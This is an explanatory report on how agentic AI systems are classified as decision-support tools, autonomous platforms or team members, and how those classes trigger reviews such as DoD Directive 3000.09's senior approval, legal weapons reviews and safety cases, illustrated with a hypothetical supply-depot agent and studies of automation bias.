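# Classifying agentic AI systems and deciding which governance reviews apply

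## Agentic AI systems and the reviews that depend on their class

An agentic AI system is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with limited human direction. Companies use such systems to write software, answer customers and process refunds. Armed forces are experimenting with them in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, according to *Lost in Definition* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Before building or using one, an organisation may need a review, such as a sign-off by senior officials, a lawyer's check or a set of trials. The required reviews often depend on the kind of system, but there is less agreement than one might expect about how to classify these systems.

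### How an agentic system works

Most current agentic systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to text with text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists two other components: tools, and instructions about how to behave. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query, a web search or a function that sends an email.

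An agentic AI system works in a loop. A person sets a goal. The model produces a plan, or at least a first step, and names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before producing its next step. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, an error occurs, or the number of turns reaches a cap. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* summarizes the design as LLMs using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment.

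The model only writes requests. For tools that developers define themselves, OpenAI's *Building agents* explains that the developer's code executes the function and returns the result. So a person can add or remove some of the system's capabilities without changing the model.

A plain chatbot stops after its reply. Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs the agentic AI business at Amazon Web Services, said in an interview that a chatbot will offer its great ideas "and then be done" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). In a travel example from Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a generative system can draft an itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks that they don't clash with the traveller's other plans.

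A fixed script acts, sometimes on thousands of records a minute, but a programmer wrote every step beforehand. One speaker in McKinsey's *Agentic AI explained* says that if a task follows strict if–then rules, "some lines of code will do just fine". Anthropic uses "workflow" for a mixed system, which runs language models along a path fixed in code, and "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own process. It calls both "agentic systems", a grouping that is convenient for engineers but less useful for people writing rules.

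### The classes and the reviews

The CSIS brief mentions three classes an evaluator might have in mind for such a system: decision-support tools, autonomous platforms and members of human-machine teams. A decision-support tool produces output to inform a decision that a person is supposed to make. An autonomous platform, which may be a vehicle or software alone, carries out its task without further human input once activated. A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that depend on one another's work to complete a shared task. A system in such a team can also be a decision-support tool or an autonomous platform.

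The best-known senior policy approval is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires top Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department describes this as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon gets. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the department last revised the directive in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive's definitions may therefore soon be out of date.

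A legal weapons review is a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct this review. The duty applies only to a "weapon, means or method" of warfare, and it is not obvious whether software that only gives advice is any of these.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Test results are part of the evidence, but someone has to explain how they support the claim. If the use or setting changes, the safety case may no longer apply to the system the organisation is running.

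Test and evaluation comprises the trials and measurements an organisation uses to judge whether a system works as needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Directive 3000.09 requires it for the hardware and software of the weapons the directive covers, so here too the requirement depends on whether a system meets a definition. Within a week of the order to rewrite the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing and limit the judgement of commanders and operators.

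Civil risk classification sorts AI systems by the harm they might do, with heavier duties for the riskier ones. The European Union's AI Act classifies them largely by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider declares, and has no separate category for agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, so existing laws cover agents under broader terms such as "AI system".

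### From definition to review

These reviews all become compulsory through the same steps. A rule defines a kind of system, and someone classifies a particular system by judging whether it fits the definition. If the system's class meets a condition in the rule, called the review trigger, the review is compulsory. An early mistake carries through to the later steps, so a required review can be missed without anyone deciding to skip it.

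In a hypothetical case, a military supply depot runs an agent that reads stock levels, forecasts demand and proposes orders for fuel and spare parts. A supply officer reads each proposal and decides whether to place the order. Because the output informs a person's decision, the depot classifies the agent as a decision-support tool. The depot's rules require a safety case and scenario tests for any system that commits money without a person's approval. The agent doesn't do this, so the depot checks only the accuracy of its forecasts.

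Six months later, the agent's proposals have been good and the officer is busy, so the depot lets the agent place orders itself. This requires almost no technical change. In the sample code of OpenAI's guide, a single line listing the tool lets a sales agent start a purchase order. The model and the forecasts stay the same, but the system now carries out its task without further human input. That makes it an autonomous platform by definition, and the condition about committing money applies. The depot must now produce a safety case and scenario tests, but it won't do so unless someone reopens the file.

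The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons doesn't apply in either month, because the agent selects no targets. Intermediate stages are harder to classify. If the officer still approves every order, but in batches of two hundred with one click, the agent is still a decision-support tool on paper, because a person is supposed to decide.

OpenAI recommends that developers use a finer-grained version of the same chain, rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also writes it, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It can then trigger an automatic pause for checks. A tool that queries stock would rate low, and one that places purchase orders would rate higher. Since each tool needs its own rating, adding the purchase tool would prompt the depot to consider the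 question it forgot to ask.

### What companies mean by an agent

The chain starts with a definition, and for the word "agent" companies have written most of the early ones. For the CSIS brief, Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen compared the definitions of leading firms on seven features:

- autonomy: whether the system can act on its own from general guidance
- reliance on an LLM
- learning from feedback
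- memory, short-term or long-term
- planning: whether it breaks a request into subtasks
- collaboration with people or other systems
- perception of its environment

Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms treated as a requirement. They gave other features varying emphasis or left them out. Even their agreement on autonomy is limited, because IBM and AWS describe a spectrum from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that update their own behaviour.

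The sharpest disagreement is over chatbots. CSIS lists IBM and OpenAI among the firms that exclude them, and OpenAI's guide says that simple chatbots "are not agents". But McKinsey's *What is an AI agent?* says that anyone who has dealt with a customer service chatbot, or asked a model for a sonnet, has probably met "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

IBM's position is more complicated than the CSIS summary suggests. IBM's *What are AI agents?* excludes only chatbots that lack tools, memory and reasoning, and describes those that have them as "agentic". It puts LLMs at the core of AI agents, but its example of the simplest type of agent is a thermostat that turns on the heating at eight every evening. An official who used this definition for a register of agentic systems would have to include such thermostats, but might have to leave out a chatbot that can discuss almost anything.

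Public bodies haven't settled the matter either. A post on the OECD's site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, calls a single tool-using system an "AI agent" and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods. Under that definition, a rule about agentic AI would not cover the depot's single purchasing agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor restricts the term in the same way, and Osmond and Jego object, arguing that one model with tools and a loop already brings the risk. Raji and Bashir quote Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI as saying that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, borrows its definition from IBM, which lends some support to the CSIS complaint that industry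 is writing the initial definitions.

Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen argue that evaluation teams could struggle to decide which safety cases or legal reviews apply when it is unclear whether a system resembles a traditional decision-support tool, an autonomous platform or a new member of a human-machine team. This is a prediction, as their comparison covers what firms publish about their products and they give no case of an evaluation team that chose the wrong review.

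The mechanism is still plausible. If the depot's agent places small orders alone and sends large ones to the officer, it acts as an autonomous platform for the small orders and a decision-support tool for the large ones. The agent and the officer also form a team, because they rely on each other to keep the depot stocked. Evaluators also look for different evidence depending on the class they have in mind. According to CSIS, people who see a decision-support system as a technical product turn to benchmarks and guardrails. People who see a platform want field trials and limits on where it may operate, and those who see a new participant in a staff's work examine how responsibility and habits change around it. An evaluator who settles on one class early may never collect the evidence associated with the others. The brief's remedy is to classify systems by where they sit in a workflow and what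 authority they hold, and to test them accordingly.

### Capability, intended use and permission

Some of the trouble comes from confusing three things that a class may describe. Capability is what a system can do. Intended use is the purpose that its developer or deployer declares. Permission is what an organisation lets it do, through passwords, tool access and approval rules. The model at the depot was capable of filling in an order form from the first day, but its declared purpose was to give advice. Its permission changed after six months. Whether its intended use also changed depends on whether anyone rewrote the paperwork.

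OpenAI's short definition of an agent comes close to this division: instructions set out what the system should do, guardrails what it should not do, and tools what it can do. But "can" covers both ability and access. A model may be able to write a purchase order but have no way to place one until someone connects the tool. Osmond and Jego make this point in criticizing the G7 governments' principles, which single out the "most advanced" models. They argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal.

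They go further and deny that autonomy comes in degrees, claiming that a system either runs in such a loop or doesn't. That seems too strong. A loop that needs approval for every order has the same architecture as one that can place orders freely, but a reviewer should treat them differently.

There is some evidence that the permission users give an agent can grow on its own as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the use of Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so many of them seem to have switched from approving actions in advance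 to watching the agent and stepping in.

The 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work time grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas gains in capability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, and treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product. The figures cover one product with a quickly growing user base, used mostly for software, where mistakes are comparatively easy to catch. Still, they show people loosening the controls without a new release to prompt anyone to revisit the classification.

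Rules differ in which of the three they use, and one directive can mix them. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can" select and engage targets after activation without further operator intervention, which is a test of capability. It defines a semi-autonomous system as one "intended to" engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Read literally, both definitions cover a weapon that can choose its own targets but whose makers intend it to engage only those an operator selects.

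Osmond and Jego object to the EU's reliance on intended purpose for a different reason. They argue that an agent puts its steps together as it goes, so the original developer can't foresee the intermediate actions, and a purpose declared in advance reveals little about them. This is persuasive for a general assistant with dozens of tools, but less so for the depot's agent if it has one ordering tool, a list of approved suppliers and a spending cap. Reviewers can't predict that agent's next order, but they can use its permissions to work out the most it could spend in a day. They couldn't get that figure from a declared purpose such as "supply planning".

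## Decision-support tools

A decision-support tool produces output that informs a decision a person is meant to make. Armed forces used such tools for decades before modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. The program follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Newer tools learn patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often can't trace how an input led to an output.

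*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists three things decision-support tools do. They indicate relevant information (for instance, by filtering reports), predict events (such as enemy troop movements), and recommend actions. The depot's purchasing agent did all three in its first six months, before it began to place orders itself.

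Nadibaidze and her co-authors warn that words like "support" and "assist" imply that the tool strengthens the person's role, when in many cases it seems to weaken it. The definition has a similar problem. It depends on what a person is *meant* to do, so an organisation can meet it by naming a responsible officer in a document.

### Support in substance

A stricter definition would look at what happens in use. A system counts as decision support in substance if it meets four conditions:

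- A person takes the decision, so nothing happens until that person acts.
- The person has enough time and information to judge the advice.
- The person can reject it.
- The person sometimes does.

A reviewer can see from the design whether a system waits for approval and offers a way to refuse, but someone has to watch people use the system to judge the rest.

Military users worry most about time. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived target recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". The commander also lacks information, having neither built nor reviewed the system and being unable to fully audit it. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces used a range of AI tools in the campaign against Iran and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages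 one every 86 seconds, though officers may have had longer to judge each target, since many work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance.

Claims about rushed approvals also need checking case by case. According to early reports, Israeli operators spent only seconds on each target that the Lavender system suggested in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that this is probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

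The last condition is the oddest, because people have few reasons to reject a very good tool's advice. If the advice is wrong once in a thousand times, a careful officer might go months without rejecting any. A record with no rejections is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the officer has stopped checking.

### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Blanchard and Bruun compare targeting decision-support systems with autonomous weapon systems, which they define much as the Pentagon's directive does. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the results.

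| | Autonomous weapon system | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Identifies, selects and attacks targets | Indicates information, predicts events or recommends actions |
| Effect on the decision to use force | Applies general choices, such as target types, that people made beforehand | Influences what people notice and how they judge a particular attack |
| Phases of targeting | The attack itself | Potentially all four, though its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration |
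| Execution | Carries out the targeting decision | A person interprets the output and acts on it |
| Path from error to harm | Direct: a false identification can lead straight to an attack | Indirect: a person must first accept the false identification and act on it |

The two kinds of system share many technical risks. AI models are opaque, battlefield data is often poor, and an adversary can tamper with it. Models also tend to fail in settings their designers didn't plan for, and they can make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. After an accident with either kind of system, investigators may struggle to explain an output or work out which of the many people involved was at fault. Using a model for decision support doesn't make it less likely to mistake a civilian for a combatant, but it does give a person a chance to notice the mistake.

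Decision-support tools add a separate risk by speeding up decisions. If people can approve attacks faster, they may launch more of them before better information arrives, for example about civilians nearby.

Blanchard and Bruun treat the boundary as movable. Their example is the US Patriot missile system, which detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. A register that listed the Patriot under only one class would be wrong whenever the crew used the other mode.

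A system can also cross the boundary without any change of setting. Blanchard and Bruun say that it becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon if operators passively approve whatever it recommends. They think this depends on the system's surroundings, what it connects to, and who may authorise what. Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system recommends targets and people formally authorise the strikes, but the process reportedly does little to slow or stop an attack once the system has recommended a target.

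### Four hard cases

**A system that ranks options.** The Pentagon's Maven Smart System marks potential targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a public demonstration in which a user selects one of these targets, looks at the strike assets nearby and compares them by measures such as time to strike. This is decision support as long as the user can see the alternatives and refuse them all. The order of the options will still influence the choice, especially if the user is in a hurry. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over two thousand staff. Such a large saving in staff might also mean that fewer people are available to question each recommendation.

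Some decision-support tools discard options before anyone sees them. Suppose a filter examines 1,000 possible courses of action and shows a commander ten. The commander decides among the ten, but the system discards the other 990 without further human input, as an autonomous platform would.

Whether a tool that filters information needs a safety case should depend on the consequences of a bad omission, since otherwise every search engine would need one. If the depot's agent omits a cheap supplier, the depot loses some money. If a targeting tool filters out a report of a school beside the target, the commander may approve the strike carefully and in good faith without knowing the school is there. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the discarded items and having someone inspect a sample of them.

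**A system that acts unless someone vetoes it** fails the first condition, because it needs no human action to proceed. Blanchard and Bruun's definition of an autonomous weapon covers the same arrangement, in which an operator may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but it functions without the operator's input. If each of the depot's orders went out after ten minutes unless the officer canceled it, the officer would have the same screen and the same power to refuse as before. But if the officer were at lunch, the depot would buy the fuel, whereas under the old arrangement it would have waited.

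**Agent Network.** In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network supports battle management and targeting, and its contractors are Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. The department says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

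On that description, Agent Network is a decision-support tool. The commander acts last and can presumably refuse. But the announcement sets no minimum time for judging an option and mentions no plan to record refusals. "Within seconds" refers to how quickly the options appear, so a commander could in principle study them for an hour. But that would defeat the tool's purpose, which is to shorten the time between spotting a development and acting on it.

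The classification also depends on what "select" means. An agent that scans thousands of reports and produces three possible targets has selected something, even if a commander picks the one to strike. It seems fairest to call the network decision support for the strike and autonomous for the earlier search. A reviewer would then check both the quality of the options and what the search misses.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official, who doesn't work on Agent Network, said many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. But *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 essay from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares,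 had already described a future in which agentic systems need people "only for a final approval". The essay questions whether control is meaningful when the person approving can't follow the system's reasoning.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The answer depends partly on how people treat machine advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output that should be questioned. It can lead to errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and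 shot the plane down.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report one of the largest experiments on automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft in partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could switch answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

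People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to make people most willing to rely on it. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 19% for the least familiar, 29% for the moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. People who had done badly during practice switched more often than those who had done well. Switching measures reliance, but it is sensible when the advice is right.

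Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while this made little difference to the comparison group. The results are encouraging for the military, but they don't show that training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52%), although the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, and the two surveys were three years apart.

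The same experiment may overstate algorithm aversion in reporting that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The public sample's 1,592 trials are close to the number expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were counted (702 people times five rounds times 45% is roughly 1,580). If so, the count treats people as rejecting correct advice when they were already right and kept their answer. By the same reasoning, the 8.3% and 18.2% may understate how often people gave way when wrong advice contradicted them.

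*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026 in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real military use. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's advice reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

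A 2026 Carnegie Endowment piece by a co-author of what appears to be the same study reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The author complains, fairly, that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. But comparing two advisers doesn't measure how many bad recommendations are approved, because an officer can trust a machine less than a colleague and still approve most of the machine's recommendations.

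A third possibility is that people ignore the tool. In realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that participants may not always consider the system's data. A tool that people ignore would pass any test based on refusals, even though it contributed nothing to their decisions.

These experiments make it hard to claim that soldiers generally rubber-stamp machine advice, but they are less informative about how soldiers treat that advice late in a long deployment. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An experiment that randomises whether advice is right may therefore miss the complacency that a good tool creates. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often as they gained experience, which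 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Some errors are also hard to notice because they match what the reviewer already believes. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a tool that looks for threats in the way people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian as a threat because their gait is missing from its training data, and an officer with similar assumptions may miss the mistake. Greipl thinks giving people more time would help but is unlikely to be enough.

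### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They stop 30 of the 100 bad recommendations and approve the other 70, so 7% of all decisions are still wrong even though a person approved each one.

This calculation assumes that every recommendation leads to one decision, that reviewers replace each error they catch with the right answer, that they catch easy and hard errors at the same rate, and that they never overturn a good recommendation.

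The last assumption is the most generous. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of good advice that they wrongly overturn. The share of wrong decisions is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a decision-support tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones. If they also overturn 5% of the 900 good recommendations, they add 45 errors to the 70 they missed. The error rate is then 11.5%, higher than the 10% from following the tool without review. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn less than about 3.3% of good recommendations. Some errors are also more serious than others. An officer who wrongly blocks a spare-parts order causes a delay, but in targeting, it may be worth blocking many sound strikes to prevent one on civilians.

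The 30% figure is an illustration. Participants in the aircraft experiments resisted wrong advice much more often than that, but the conditions helped them. They gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check it against three listed features. An officer who sees the machine's answer first and has no independent picture of the target would probably do worse. Organisations could ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's, as the experiments did.

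### When people nearly always follow the advice

Blanchard and Bruun's concern about passive approval suggests a more general argument:

1. Whatever settles which option happens has made the decision.
2. If a person nearly always follows a system's advice, the outcome changes when the advice changes and rarely changes otherwise.
3. So the advice settles which option happens.
4. So the system makes the decision, and the person's approval is a formality.

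One can reject the first premise and hold that a decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. A patient who always takes the doctor's advice still decides whether to have an operation, because nobody may operate without the patient's consent.

The second premise has a different problem, because people can agree with a tool whether or not they checked its advice. In the worked example, reviewers who caught only 30% of the errors followed the advice 97% of the time and let 70 errors through. Perfect reviewers would have followed it at a similar rate, 90%, but let no errors through. The important question is whether the person would have refused if the advice had been wrong.

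Defenders of these systems reply that responsibility and the power to refuse still rest with the person. Blanchard and Bruun agree about responsibility, saying people cannot transfer it to a machine. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says a foundational principle of the Israeli military is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Superiors can be responsible too. Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation rather than the individual operator if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

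The reply is right about who should answer for a bad strike, but it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. A commander who lacks time or information can have full legal responsibility and still add no protection. The Modern War Institute at West Point also warns that commanders may unconsciously shift accountability to the system, reasoning that it recommended or confirmed their choice. Since reviews are supposed to prevent harm, they should depend on whether the person can and does stop errors, as well as on who signs off.

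An organisation can measure how carefully a person checks an agent's recommendations by planting errors. The depot could add ten absurd orders to one of the officer's batches of two hundred, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a supplier. If the officer approves the whole batch with one click, the depot should treat its agent as an autonomous platform and produce the safety case, even if the officer is the decision-maker on paper. If the officer finds nine of the ten, the agent is still a decision-support tool, even if the officer hasn't refused a real order in months.

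## Autonomous platforms and autonomous weapons

An autonomous platform, such as the depot's agent once it places its own orders, needs no human input after activation. A person still picks the task, switches the platform on and may be able to stop it.

The label "autonomous" only makes sense for a particular task. A drone that takes off, avoids obstacles and finds its way home by itself is autonomous at flying, but not at attacking if an operator must approve the target before it can fire. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan's July 2026 essay in Just Security, describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Operators controlled it for most of the flight, until the final dive, when it could pursue the chosen target even if the radio link failed.

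For armed systems, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the clearest example of definitions that decide whether a review happens.

### Four definitions

The Department of Defense issued the 2023 text of the directive on 25 January of that year, replacing one from November 2012. Its autonomous weapons "can" select and engage targets without further operator intervention, while its semi-autonomous ones are "intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. Two more definitions refine these:

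- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon with a design that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of enemy aircraft.

A supervised weapon is still an autonomous one, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages.

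An operator who sends a weapon to hunt for a particular model of tank has selected a type of target, not a specific target group such as one column of tanks.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this seems to change nothing, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so software would not qualify.

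### The senior review as a decision tree

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. An armed service or defence agency that wants a weapon would work through roughly these questions:

1. Does the directive apply at all? It leaves out cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It also leaves out mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually. For anything on this list, the questions end here.
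2. Does an earlier senior approval still cover the weapon, or is its only intended use semi-autonomous? If either is true, it needs no new senior review.
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel (equipment rather than people) to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks? If so, it is exempt.
4. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on deployment? If so, it is exempt.
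5. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only to materiel? If so, it is exempt.

A weapon needs senior review if the directive covers it and the answer to each of the other four questions is "no." If the reviewers refuse approval, the service may not develop or field the weapon.

The exclusions in the first question leave out some systems that choose targets. The directive doesn't cover an agent that picks computer networks and attacks them without an operator, because the attack takes place in cyberspace. It also doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds tanks and passes their coordinates to a gun crew. Other policies may cover both systems, but these three approvals don't apply to them.

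The four exempted uses (semi-autonomous use and questions 3 to 5) are exempt only from the senior review, so the directive's testing rules and legal review requirement still apply to them. The exemptions for supervised weapons probably exist because people can't approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once. The Patriot in "auto-fire" mode would qualify when it shoots down missiles aimed at a staffed base.

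None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. An autonomous weapon that selects human targets therefore always needs the senior review, and so does almost any autonomous weapon for offensive use. The directive doesn't ban either kind.

Three officials must all review and approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. For weapons outside the major acquisition programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use, so it doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments.

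The officials have a list of things to verify at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations have confirmed this for the weapon, its interfaces, the doctrine and the training |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
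| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand |
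| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The phrase about human judgement is the vaguest on the list, and the directive doesn't define it. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgement varies with the setting. That is reasonable for a policy covering everything from ship defences to drones, but it leaves the three officials without a fixed standard for refusing a weapon.

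The military service that wants a weapon also makes the first judgement about its class. A working group with members from policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on whether the weapon needs senior review, but only if the service or agency asks. As a safeguard, the Department of Defense calls for acquisition guidance that requires sponsors to document every decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

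A modified weapon needs a new review if the changes are substantial enough to take it outside its earlier approval. The relevant changes are to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. There is no numerical threshold. If officials approved a drone for attacking warships in open sea, using it in a crowded harbour would probably need a new review. The answer is less clear if only the model inside the system is replaced. Much depends on how narrowly officials wrote the original approval.

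Commanders have a separate duty to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exempted uses without specific approval. This gives someone in a combat command the job of noticing when a system changes class, a job no one had at the depot when the agent changed class.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the whole review process. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons and expected duration.

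### Four cases

**The Harpy**, an Israeli drone, could find and attack enemy radar transmitters by the early 1990s. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the decision tree gives the same result. The operator chooses where to send the Harpy but not which radar it hits, and "enemy radars" is a type of target rather than a specific group the operator has selected. Although the Harpy attacks equipment, it uses kinetic force and hunts for radars rather than intercepting an incoming attack, so a US service would need both approvals to develop and field such a drone.

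Tactics could change the answer. The directive would count a homing munition as semi-autonomous if an operator had picked out one known radar and the crew timed the launch so that no other radar was likely to be in the seeker's view. A service that intended only this use could avoid the senior review with the same hardware.

Anduril's Lattice software enables its Altius 600 and 700 drones to recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage.

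Software could let the same drone operate in two ways that lead to different reviews. A drone that attacks unless its supervisor stops it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs senior approval if its purpose is offensive. A drone that waits for the operator's decision is semi-autonomous and doesn't need that approval.

Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on both what it can do and how its sponsor intends to use it. A weapon with autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs review if its sponsor intends to use the autonomous one, but the flow chart exempts it if the sponsor intends only semi-autonomous use. A military service could buy drones that are able to attack alone and skip the review by declaring that operators will approve every strike. Commanders would need approval to drop that restriction later, perhaps during a war, and senior officials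 would then be examining the autonomous mode for the first time.

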